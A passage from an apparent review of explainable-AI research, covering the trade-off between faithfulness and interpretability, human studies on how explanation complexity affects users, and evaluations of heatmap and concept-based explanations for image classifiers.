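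Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance and the difficulty of its task. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They do not try to define interpretability. Instead, they assume that an interpretable explanation must at least be short, and show that even this is impossible when the other conditions hold. Leaving out a small logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality is:

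average surprise + average explanation length ≥ average complexity of the right answer

All three quantities are in bits. Surprise, the measure of performance, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question.

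The inequality makes sense in terms of data compression. Someone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities. They then need only a few more bits, roughly as many as the surprise, to pick out the right answer. Together, the explanation and these bits form a program for producing the answer, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

Suppose the shortest program for a chatbot's ideal 500-word reply is 3,000 bits long, and the model's surprise is 1,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least 2,000 bits, or about 285 characters at 7 bits each, which is much shorter than the reply. The inequality can never require an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can always contain the output and print it.

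The inequality therefore gives almost no information for the three running examples. Choosing "Labrador" from a thousand labels takes about 10 bits, a positive or negative rating takes one, and a whole-number percentage takes seven. The unknown constant in the inequality could be larger than any of these. The inequality is more restrictive for an image generator, whose output can contain a million bits. Suzuki and Wang note that one can also treat a network's internal values as part of its output, which would make a classifier's outputs long too.

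Their definition of complete faithfulness is also unusual. Any text counts as a completely faithful explanation of one case if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities for that case. For the hospital's patient, "31%" would qualify, although it gives no reason for the prediction.

Complete faithfulness is much more demanding for the model as a whole. Suzuki and Wang point out that a network's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation, but that a model with 7 billion weights, at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year and need seven years to finish. This rules out the weights as an explanation for people, but it does not rule out a much shorter complete description.

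Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations and leave partial faithfulness to future work. They also accept that nobody can calculate how complex a task like text generation is. They hypothesize that such tasks are complex enough, on the grounds that text generation did not work well before large language models. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete, which is a reasonable precaution. But "incomplete" covers everything from an explanation that is wrong about one patient in a trillion to one that has nothing to do with the model.

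### Explaining one case

One way to ease the trade-off is to explain the model for only some patients at a time. The risk score above is exactly 4*a* + *c* for patients without *b* and exactly 2 + 8*a* + *c* for patients with *b*. Both formulas are shorter than the full model and have no interaction.

Rao proves that, for a given length, the largest error of the best explanation for one region is never greater than that of the best explanation for the whole model, because the global explanation can be reused locally and a better local one may exist. But readers may apply a local explanation too widely. For example, a doctor who learned from a patient without *b* that *a* adds 4 points would underestimate *a*'s effect in a patient with *b*.

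Faithfulness is easy to achieve when an explanation covers only a very small region. Suppose a patient's estimated risk is 31% and changes by at most half a percentage point for each unit of blood pressure. The statement "the risk is 31%" is then accurate to within one percentage point for all otherwise identical patients whose blood pressure is within 2 units of the original patient's. The statement has high local fidelity and uses no features, but it explains nothing. A useful local explanation has to cover enough variation to show which features affect the estimate.

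Koriche and colleagues offer guarantees for short local explanations of any model whose inputs have been turned into yes/no conditions. In one of their examples, a bank's model approves a loan, and a rule that guarantees approval needs six conditions. A shorter rule has only two, a high enough income and a low enough debt ratio, but the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both. They call this percentage the relevance error.

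A list of conditions does not show how much each one matters or in which direction, so they replace the list with a linear formula that has at most *k* non-zero weights. An applicant offered an interest rate of 8% might learn that a low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raised it by 11. The formula must also match the model's output exactly for the case being explained, a requirement they call anchoring.

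SHAP explanations are also tied to the model's output, but they usually give every feature a score, and if only the largest few are kept, the scores no longer add up to the correct total. LIME's short formulas may not match the model's output for the case they explain.

Anchoring makes the formula exactly right about one patient's score but worse at describing what the two findings do, as the risk score shows. The two-feature formula gave 5.5 for the patient with only *a*, whose correct score is 4. The best formula of the same form that gives 4 is −1 + 5*a* + 5*b*. It captures 86% of the variance across all patients, down from 91%, and it gives *a* and *b* equal weight, which the earlier formula did not.

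Finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is very hard. With 100 conditions, there are about 75 million ways to choose five, and for each choice a program has to average over an enormous number of matching inputs. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which puts it beyond the reach of any known efficient algorithm. They minimise the fidelity error instead, which is the average squared difference between the formula and the model over randomly altered copies of the input, scaled so that it is comparable with the relevance error. They then prove a link between the two:

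relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^*k* × fidelity error

The parameter σ (sigma) controls how close the copies stay to the original. At σ = 2, each condition has an 88% chance of staying the same, so with five conditions, at least 53% of copies match the original on all of them. Even if all the error fell on those copies, their average error would be at most 1/0.53, or 1.9, times the overall average. This factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. If a five-condition explanation of a yes/no model has a fidelity error of 0.02 at σ = 2, the model gives a different answer in at most 3.8% of matching cases.

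A low fidelity error guarantees a fairly low relevance error, but the reverse is not true. An explanation that works well for the matching cases may do badly elsewhere, and the method may then reject it. The guarantee also weakens when the fidelity error has to be estimated from samples. With 100 conditions and *k* = 5, the theory requires about 2.9 million queries to the model to keep the estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. At σ = 2, that margin alone adds 0.19 to the possible relevance error, or 19% of matching cases.

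Koriche and colleagues describe these numbers as conservative and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. In their experiments, their two algorithms consistently had lower relevance errors than LIME. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its explanation being allowed to be wrong about the case being explained. Their work improves what a formula of fixed length can guarantee, but it does not address whether readers understand five weights or whether additive weights are the right kind of term. An additive formula could include the interaction between *a* and *b* only if someone had first defined "both *a* and *b*" as a separate condition.

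### Changing the vocabulary, the order or the model

Defining new terms is another way to ease the trade-off. If *d* stands for "both *a* and *b*", the risk score becomes 4*a* + 2*b* + *c* + 4*d*, which is additive and exact, but the complexity is now in the definition of *d*. The new term is worthwhile if *d* is already a cognitive chunk for readers, or if they will use it often enough to justify learning it. It is less useful for a patient who will see only one explanation and has to learn the term first.

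Suzuki and Wang argue that using a larger set of characters does not really ease the limit on interpretability, because the text can be shorter but each character carries more information. That is true for a reader who has to decode every character from scratch, but less so for one who already knows the concepts.

An explanation can also start short and reveal more on request. A screen for the risk score might first show that *a* and *b* both raise the risk, then the extra 4 points for having both, and finally the effect of *c*. The full explanation contains the same information, but the reader doesn't have to take it in all at once. A reader who stops early still gets a less faithful explanation.

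The layers also need to be consistent. If the first screen gives *a* 6 points and the second gives it 4, the reader may wonder which is true. "4 points, or 8 with *b*" takes slightly longer to read but avoids the contradiction. For a similar reason, Rao suggests giving more detail where the model's output changes quickly and less where it is nearly constant.

The remaining option is to replace the model with one simple enough to be its own explanation, such as −0.5 + 6*a* + 4*b*. Suzuki and Wang's theorem allows this, since the simpler model gives up some performance in return for complete faithfulness. Performance really suffers only if the extra 4 points reflected something true about patients rather than a quirk of the training data. The section on patient records covers the evidence from clinical models.

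The change also moves any error from the explanation to the decision. Suppose doctors treat everyone who scores at least 5. Under the original model, the patient with only *a* scores 4 and goes untreated, even though the two-feature explanation gives a score of 5.5. Under the simpler model, the patient scores 5.5 and is treated. Staff can now see exactly why, and can object if they think the formula is wrong.

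## Which kinds of complexity make explanations harder to use

Using a penalty such as λ assumes that every added feature is equally hard on the reader. Researchers at Harvard and Google Brain tested such assumptions by writing artificial explanations and changing one kind of complexity at a time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports the first round, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger one with more tasks.

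### Rules about aliens

The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied some aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat, or which drugs would treat it. The explanation was a decision set, which is a list of separate rules with conditions on the left and a recommendation on the right. One rule might look like this:

weekend and windy → fruit and grains

Participants had no prior knowledge of what the aliens ate, so they had to rely on the rules, much as people in the experiment by Baer and colleagues had to rely on the highlights because the curves were meaningless. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains. Every question involved a different alien, so earlier answers did not help.

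Length was the first kind of complexity. The lists had between 2 and 10 rules, and each recommendation had either 2 or 5 terms. The second kind was the number of new concepts, from one to five. "Windy" in the rule above is one of these, because another line defines it as "checking the news or coughing". Some participants' questions used such names, while others spelled the condition out wherever it occurred:

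(checking the news or coughing) and weekend → fruit and grains

The third kind was repetition, meaning how often the alien's observed conditions recurred across the rules. With more repetition, the reader has to check more rules before finding the one that applies.

In the first round, participants only checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the second, they also chose a suitable recommendation themselves (forward simulation) and judged whether changing one observation would change the verdict on a recommendation (a counterfactual question). The researchers told them to prioritize accuracy over speed.

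The two rounds had 600 and 900 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the analyses kept only 452 and 367, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the second round, attributes these exclusions to material designed for expert users. The results therefore describe people who could already work through such rules.

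The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly. Each figure is the estimated effect of one extra unit multiplied by the number of units, and the ranges cover the food and medical versions.

| Change to the explanation | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 rules to 10 | 26–30 | 8–9 |
| From 2 terms per recommendation to 5 | 4–5 | 5–7 |
| From 1 new concept to 5 | 18–34 | 24 |
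| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 12–15 | 8–13 |
| From 2 appearances of each condition to 5 | 6–7 | 3–6 |

Lage and colleagues summarise the 2019 effects as roughly 20 seconds for new concepts and 10 seconds for length. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of length was significant in only one of the two domains, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Earlier methods for designing rule-based explanations tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which is much the same as reducing repetition. Shortening the lists and using fewer definitions might help more.

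It is less certain that new concepts add more difficulty than extra length. In the 2018 round, eight extra rules slowed people about as much as four extra concepts did. The comparison is also uneven because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could scan a longer list for the conditions that mattered. A long list might take much longer to use if every rule contributed to the answer, as every term does in an additive formula.

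Both teams expected named concepts to be quicker to use than spelled-out ones, but found the opposite. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. In their experiment, each name also appeared only twice in the rules, so learning it saved little rereading. Names like "windy" for coughing were also unfamiliar, whereas a cardiologist already knows what "kidney function" covers. These results therefore reflect the effort of learning new terms, and Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity would reverse the effect.

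Complexity affected accuracy much less than it affected speed. In the 2019 experiments, no kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a forward simulation question. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly as rules were added and rose slightly with more new concepts, though both trends were clear only in the medical version. Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of difficulty make people read more carefully.

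Participants also rated the slower explanations as harder to use. However, they earned a fixed fee, so slower explanations lowered their hourly pay, which may partly explain the ratings.

### When the reader is in a hurry

Participants in these experiments could take as long as they needed, so harder explanations slowed them down rather than making them less accurate. Many readers have limited time. Suppose a doctor has one minute per patient and needs 50 seconds to use an explanation. If four more concepts add 24 seconds, the doctor must either stop before reaching the answer or take time from the next patient.

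Lage and colleagues expect explanations that slow people down to cause errors under a time limit. Their pilot studies support this, since accuracy fell sharply when participants had to answer quickly, and people guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question blank. But the pilots do not establish which kind of complexity causes the most errors under time pressure, and it may not be the kind that slows people most. Definitions could cause more errors than length, because a hurried reader can still search a long list for the right rule but cannot use a rule after skipping a definition it depends on. But a long list might also make a hurried reader give up, and then length would be the bigger problem.

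Longer explanations have made people less accurate in at least one other setting. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), who varied the size of a house-price model and whether people could see how it worked. People predicted the model's output less accurately when it was larger and when it was a black box. One possible reason for the difference from the alien experiments is that a price depends on all the features together, so each extra feature adds a step to the calculation.

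Lage and colleagues leave to future work the question of how predicting a model's output relates to noticing that the output is wrong. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. In one, on a recommendation system, people needed fairly complete explanations to understand accurately how it worked. In another, on clinical decision support, overly detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while short or absent ones prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

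Most of the evidence in this section comes from written rules and tables of features, so applying it to images and text is an inference. A heatmap has no lines to count or terms to look up, and highlighted words belong to a sentence whose grammar the reader already knows. The closest match to written rules is probably a concept explanation of an image, where a label such as "irregular border" may need defining before it is useful. The section on images covers how many such concepts people can handle.

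### Short explanations can seem incomplete

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, ran an online study in early 2024 in which 280 people rated explanations of a small neural network that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Explanations with one feature did not always get the best ratings, so people wanted more from an explanation than less to read.

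The explanations mentioned one, two or three features and took one of three forms. The first was a plain explanation, which gave the most relevant features as reasons, and the second was an ordinary counterfactual. The third, a "complex counterfactual", combined the first two in an "even if" sentence describing changes that would not have altered the prediction. Each participant saw only one form and rated eight explanations.

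Participants found explanations with two or three features understandable in more than 80% of their answers, and slightly more often with two than with three. With one feature, the figure was less than 75%. The share who found the explanation detailed enough rose from about 35% with one feature to 50% with two and 60% with three. Extra features made plain explanations more understandable, made little difference to counterfactuals, and made the "even if" sentences less understandable.

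Liedeker and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" at medium complexity but call their results preliminary. The study used at most three features, so it cannot show at what length a list becomes too long. The researchers also assumed the ranking of the three forms by complexity, based partly on earlier findings about what people understand and trust.

These ratings don't necessarily conflict with those from the alien experiments, where people found longer explanations harder. Participants in the alien experiments rated how hard it was to use an explanation to answer a question, while those in the credit study judged whether the explanation was understandable and sufficient. "High risk because of the loan's duration" is quick to read but leaves out the rest of the application. It is reasonable to want more detail there, though the study did not test whether people who got it could predict the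 model's output any better.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Gaps in an explanation are more dangerous when readers fill them without noticing, because readers who notice a gap can ask for more. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure this unnoticed gap-filling in 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The models were a decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). Both are simple enough to inspect directly, so the researchers could ensure that every explanation was faithful and that any misunderstanding came from the reader.

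Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two statements. For example, a bar chart of feature importance shows how much the model relies on body mass index overall, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement about direction was therefore "cannot infer".

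| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | What the unanswerable statement concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two features change one person's prediction | 85% | Whether those two features matter most |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | Whether a feature raises or lowers the risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | Whether the features it changes matter most |
| The model itself | 50% | The effect of several features together |

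People did far worse on the unanswerable statements. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, not much more than the third expected from random guessing. With the map, many people thought the two features shown were the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. People who did well on the answerable statements, which tested whether they understood what an explanation contained, were not significantly better at the unanswerable ones.

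For the bar chart and for the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues checked whether part of this gap could arise because unsure people choose "cannot infer" as a safe option. Less confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times in eight questions, compared with 1.88).

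They conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more likely people are to misread it. Their results only partly support this. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the map and the bar chart, and people misread them less. But the full model was the hardest to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy explanations. The map, which people understood best, also showed no significant confidence gap. It is safer to conclude that readers often miss the limits of a faithful explanation, whether or not they find it easy to understand.

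This affects how to count complexity. The bar chart could include a line such as "These bars do not show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk", and Xuan and colleagues suggest stating limits in this way. The line would make the explanation longer by any measure in the earlier sections. It would not improve a fidelity score, because it adds no information about the model, but it might prevent the most common mistake.

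### The best explanation depends on the task

More detail slowed readers down in one study and satisfied them in another. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) suggest that such findings conflict because different tasks need explanations with different properties. They first ran experiments on simulated users, then tested the most promising results on people.

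Each simulated user was a small decision tree that learned a task from ten examples. The explanations were attribution scores of four kinds. The researchers made one kind sparse, with most scores set to zero, and another robust, so that the scores barely changed between similar inputs. A third kind was both sparse and robust. The fourth had neither restriction, so it could match the model as closely as possible near each input, and it was the most faithful.

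The researchers recruited 287 people for the human experiments, and 156 of them passed the comprehension checks. The setting was again alien medicine. Participants studied ten examples with the right answers and then answered 30 questions. Each combination of task and explanation had a median of only ten participants.

One task was to decide whether an alien doctor had used a forbidden trait, "glow", in a diagnosis. The most faithful explanations beat all three alternatives on this task, both in the simulation and with people. The doctor often relied on glow only slightly. A small attribution score for glow reveals this, but a sparse explanation may round that score down to zero. One participant who saw sparse explanations stopped trusting them after noticing that glow scored zero even in training examples where the doctor had used it.

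Another task was to judge whether a change in one measurement would raise or lower a patient's risk score. In the simulation, robust explanations were best for this task. The model's risk score followed a steady trend with small ripples on top. The most faithful explanation described the slope at the patient's exact position, where a ripple might run against the trend, while the robust one described the trend. Because the question was about moving away from that position, the robust explanation gave the better answer despite being less faithful.

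The human results were weaker. Across all participants, robust explanations significantly outperformed only sparse ones. Many people who saw robust explanations worked out the pattern from the training examples and ignored the explanation. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore. If so, some of the benefit came from people ignoring the explanation.

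In the third task, forward simulation, participants diagnosed an alien as healthy or sick by multiplying each measurement by its score and adding the results. The simulated users did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations when they could calculate the whole sum. When they could use only the two largest scores, a limit meant to represent a reader's limited attention, they did best with sparse explanations.

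The researchers tested this prediction on people by adding a countdown clock. They report that the results confirmed it, but across all participants, no explanations differed significantly from each other under time pressure. Sparse explanations beat the most faithful ones only among the top-scoring half of each group, about five people per explanation. It is plausible that shorter explanations help people in a hurry, but there is still little direct evidence for it.

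Of the 17 differences found in the simulation, 7 also appeared across all the human participants, and none clearly reversed. The evidence is strongest for the forbidden trait, where shortening the explanation removed information people needed. Similarly, a list of the five strongest features in a bank's model could be accurate and quick to read, but it would not help an auditor check whether the model uses gender if gender ranked sixth.

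## Images: heatmaps, concepts and prototypes

Heatmaps are harder to simplify than lists of features. A program can cut a list off after the first few features, but the method that produces a heatmap largely determines how much detail it contains.

### From a photograph to a heatmap

Suppose a classifier takes a 224 × 224 pixel photograph and calculates a score for "Labrador". In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) compared six ways to turn such a score into a heatmap. The settings below are from their paper.

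The simplest heatmap is a gradient map. The brighter a pixel is on the map, the faster the score would rise or fall if that pixel's colour changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all 50,176 pixels. The map can show a single whisker, but it often looks speckled because the gradient can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels.

Three other methods score each pixel. SmoothGrad calculates the gradient for 80 copies of the photograph with random noise added and averages the results, which removes some of the speckle. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients brightens the image in 80 steps from black to the original, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's value. If zero stands for black, the last two methods always give a black pixel a score of zero. They can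 therefore miss the fur of a black Labrador even if the classifier relies on it.

Grad-CAM works on a later stage of the network, where the photograph has already become a coarse grid. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, and each of 2,048 filters has its own grid of responses. One filter might respond to muzzles, for example, and another to grass. The program then takes four steps:

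1. It averages the gradient of the "Labrador" score over each filter's grid, which gives the filter a weight.
2. It multiplies each filter's responses by its weight and adds the grids together, cell by cell.
3. It sets negative totals to zero.
4. It enlarges the result to the size of the photograph, blending the values between cells.

Suppose there were only two filters, one for muzzles with a weight of 0.5 and one for grass with a weight of −0.2. A cell with responses of 4 and 1 would score 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell on the lawn with responses of 0 and 5 would score −1, so it would be blank on the map.

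A program can make an occlusion map without access to the inside of the network. It covers one square of the photograph with black, records how far the score falls, and moves on to the next square. A 10-by-10 grid of squares gives 100 values. As with the deletion test, the score could fall either because the muzzle is missing or because the black square is unfamiliar to the network.

| Heatmap | Separate values for this photograph | Typical appearance |
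|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 50,176 | Detailed and speckled |
| SmoothGrad | 50,176 | Detailed, with less speckle |
| Occlusion | 100 | Blocky |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 49 | Smooth and coarse |

A Grad-CAM map looks smooth because the program stretches 49 values, one for each cell of 32 × 32 pixels, over the whole photograph. It would look just as smooth if the classifier relied on a few whiskers. The speckle in a gradient map can mislead in the opposite way, by making one large region look like many small ones.

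### Learning to predict a classifier from heatmaps

Colin and colleagues tested whether these heatmaps helped people predict the outputs of three classifiers. The first separated huskies from wolves. It had learned from a biased set of photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than on the animal. The second separated the leaves of two plant families, which people can't tell apart by overall shape but which differ in fine details such as veins and edges. The third was a standard classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, two categories in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For the huskies and the foxes, the researchers chose examples so that half of each classifier's predictions were wrong, so anyone who simply named the animal shown would score 50%.

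Participants first studied five images with the classifier's predictions. Depending on their group, they saw one kind of heatmap, no heatmap, or a control heatmap that marked eye-catching regions without using the classifier. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images, and they repeated the whole procedure twice. During the tests they could look back at the latest five examples, but the new images had no heatmaps, so that a heatmap couldn't give away the answer, for example by always being brighter for one class.

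The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz and attention checks, or about 30 per group. They divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps. For example, after the first five husky and wolf photographs, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 77.6% of outputs, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.39. The utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios across the three rounds. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

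| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Scores in bold are significantly better than those without a heatmap. Three methods helped with the huskies and wolves, three with the leaves and none with the foxes. The gains on leaves were smaller, partly because people without heatmaps already predicted 79% of outputs correctly by the last round. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on leaves the control group did slightly better than the group without heatmaps.

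The best method depended on the size of the feature the classifier used. Grad-CAM and occlusion maps were the most useful when the classifier relied on the large background. The gradient map tied for last among the real heatmaps there, but tied for first on leaves, where the classifier relied on veins and edges. Colin and colleagues suggest that the gradient map broke the background into so many speckles that people couldn't tell whether the whole patch mattered or some combination of small parts. On leaves, the Grad-CAM cells and occlusion squares were too big to isolate a vein. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both cases. Choosing a heatmap by feature size is difficult in practice, because the size of the relevant feature is often one of the things people want to find out.

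### Faithfulness scores and file sizes

Faithfulness scores did not show which heatmap methods helped people. Colin and colleagues scored each method by deletion and found at most a weak, possibly negative, relation with utility. Some of the methods that helped people least had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted utility no better.

This comparison has only six heatmap methods per classifier, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from faithfulness. The deletion score is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Colin and colleagues cite the criticism that such tests favour methods that replace missing pixels the same way the test does, as occlusion does when both black pixels out. But the result shows that a developer can't assume people will learn the most from the heatmap with the best deletion score.

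They measured complexity by the size of the heatmap as a compressed JPEG file. The least complex heatmaps were the most useful for the huskies and wolves. The relation was inconclusive for the leaves, and the heatmaps gave no benefit for the foxes. The husky result may not be due to complexity, since coarse maps compress well and also happened to suit a classifier that relied on the background. This experiment didn't vary the smoothness of the maps while keeping the size of the relevant feature constant, which could have separated the two causes.

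### Where, but not what

The heatmaps for the foxes were about as faithful and simple as those for the other classifiers, so Colin and colleagues looked for a different reason for the failure. They argue that a heatmap shows where the important part of an image is but not what about it matters. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the classifier could be responding to their length, their colour, the shape of the tips or the fur inside, so a viewer who sees the ears highlighted on both kinds of fox learns very little. For the huskies and wolves, the location was almost enough, because people who looked at the background could see the snow.

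To test this idea, they cut out the patches that each heatmap marked as most important and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked, using a score that approximates human judgements. The similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for the leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across methods and classifiers, heatmaps were less useful when the patches looked more alike.

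The explanation is plausible, but the data do not support a clear similarity threshold above which heatmaps fail. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41 on leaves, as high as any of the fox maps, and it still helped people significantly. The fox classifier's mistakes also may not have followed a rule as simple as the husky classifier's, which people could learn from 15 examples, so naming the relevant features might not have helped either.

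In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found further evidence that the area a heatmap highlights reveals little about the reason for a prediction, because a map for the wrong label can also centre on the object and look sensible. For ImageNet photographs that a classifier got right, they made one Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and another for the runner-up. The brightest point fell on the object in 95% of the maps for the predicted class and in 93% of the maps for the runner-up. For bird photographs, the figures were 92% and 74%.

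### Adding names

A concept explanation names the things in an image that affect its classification. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for a classifier that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The explanation of "bedroom" adds 4.2 points if the photograph contains a bed, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, adds 1.3 for sky, and so on through 37 objects.

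This explanation is a surrogate. To make it, the researchers ran the classifier on a probe dataset, a separate set of photographs in which people had labelled the objects. They then fitted a formula that predicts the classifier's outputs from those labels, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts down. The formula can only include objects that somebody labelled. If the classifier relies on the angle of the light, the formula will leave it out or attribute its effect to something that tends to occur with it, such as windows.

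The explanations depended heavily on the choice of probe dataset. For "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, but plaything and road with another. The second dataset also made "dog" one of the top concepts for "corn field", perhaps because dogs appeared in 12% of its photographs and only 0.5% of the first dataset's. The classifier was the same, so at least one of the explanations described it poorly.

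Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how faithful any such formula could be. They kept the classifier's internal features, which contain far more information than a list of objects, and retrained only its last layer to reproduce its predictions on the probe photographs. The retrained classifier agreed with the original on 75.7% of photographs from the first dataset and 63.7% from the second. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on the faithfulness of explanations built from the same photographs.

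The concepts were also generally harder to learn than the scenes they were used to explain. When the researchers trained simple detectors for both, the median detection score across the whole vocabulary was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All five of the main concepts for "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. An explanation that derives "bathroom" from "toilet" and "shower" implies that the classifier recognises toilets and showers first, but it may recognise bathrooms in some other way, and the concepts may only be things that bathrooms usually contain.

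### How many concepts people can use

In the same work, 125 people on Mechanical Turk used explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each photograph, they ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface calculated scores for four possible scenes from their ticks. They then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

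| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of the objects in the photograph. They also spent less time on each concept, at most about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. So longer explanations reduced accuracy on individual concepts, unlike in the 2019 alien experiments, where people could skip rules that didn't apply.

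Prediction accuracy barely changed with the number of concepts. For the concept groups, though, the last column shows how often the concepts people ticked gave the highest score to the right scene, not which scene people chose. It therefore measures how well they spotted objects more than how well they reasoned. The researchers used only photographs for which perfect ticking would have led to the classifier's answer, so all errors came from objects that people missed or wrongly ticked. This choice also hid any harm from unfaithful explanations, because it excluded cases where the formula and the classifier disagreed.

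Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, using a bar chart that showed how often each one matched the classifier. 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. Some wrote that they wanted the most correct explanation available, while others stopped where more concepts brought little improvement. Participants were therefore setting different values of λ, the weight on complexity in the trade-off formula.

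Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, which is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the experiment did not find a threshold there. Recognition had already fallen by 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts, and nobody tried to recognise more than 32. Participants' preferences also depended on the accuracy figures in the bar chart, so a steeper gain in accuracy from 32 to 64 concepts might have persuaded more people to accept the longer list. The researchers expect developers debugging a model to tolerate more concepts than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

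### Which concepts are enough

An explanation may need even fewer than eight concepts. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts that determine a prediction. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when the program erases all other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. In both cases, every concept in the set must be necessary. These definitions resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness for highlighted words, but apply to concepts inside the network.

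To erase a concept such as "harbour", the program first locates it using CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space. Averaging the representations of several captions about harbours gives a direction for "harbour" in that space. A linear formula translates between CLIP's numbers and those inside the classifier. The program removes the harbour direction from a photograph's representation, translates the result back and runs the last part of the classifier again. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction.

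A single photograph can have hundreds of these minimal sets, so Canizales and colleagues looked for sets that applied to many photographs, such as all the truck photographs that a classifier got wrong. In the four groups they describe in most detail, five or fewer sets covered every photograph with at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more photographs than larger sets did.

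The method partly accounts for the last result, in which simple explanations appear to be the most general. If "harbour" is enough to explain a photograph, "harbour and sea" does not count for it, because "sea" is unnecessary. Larger sets therefore do not count for any photograph that one of their smaller parts can explain. One of the three search algorithms also tried only sets of one or two concepts, and another stopped after 250 attempts. The advantage of small sets may be real, but its size is uncertain.

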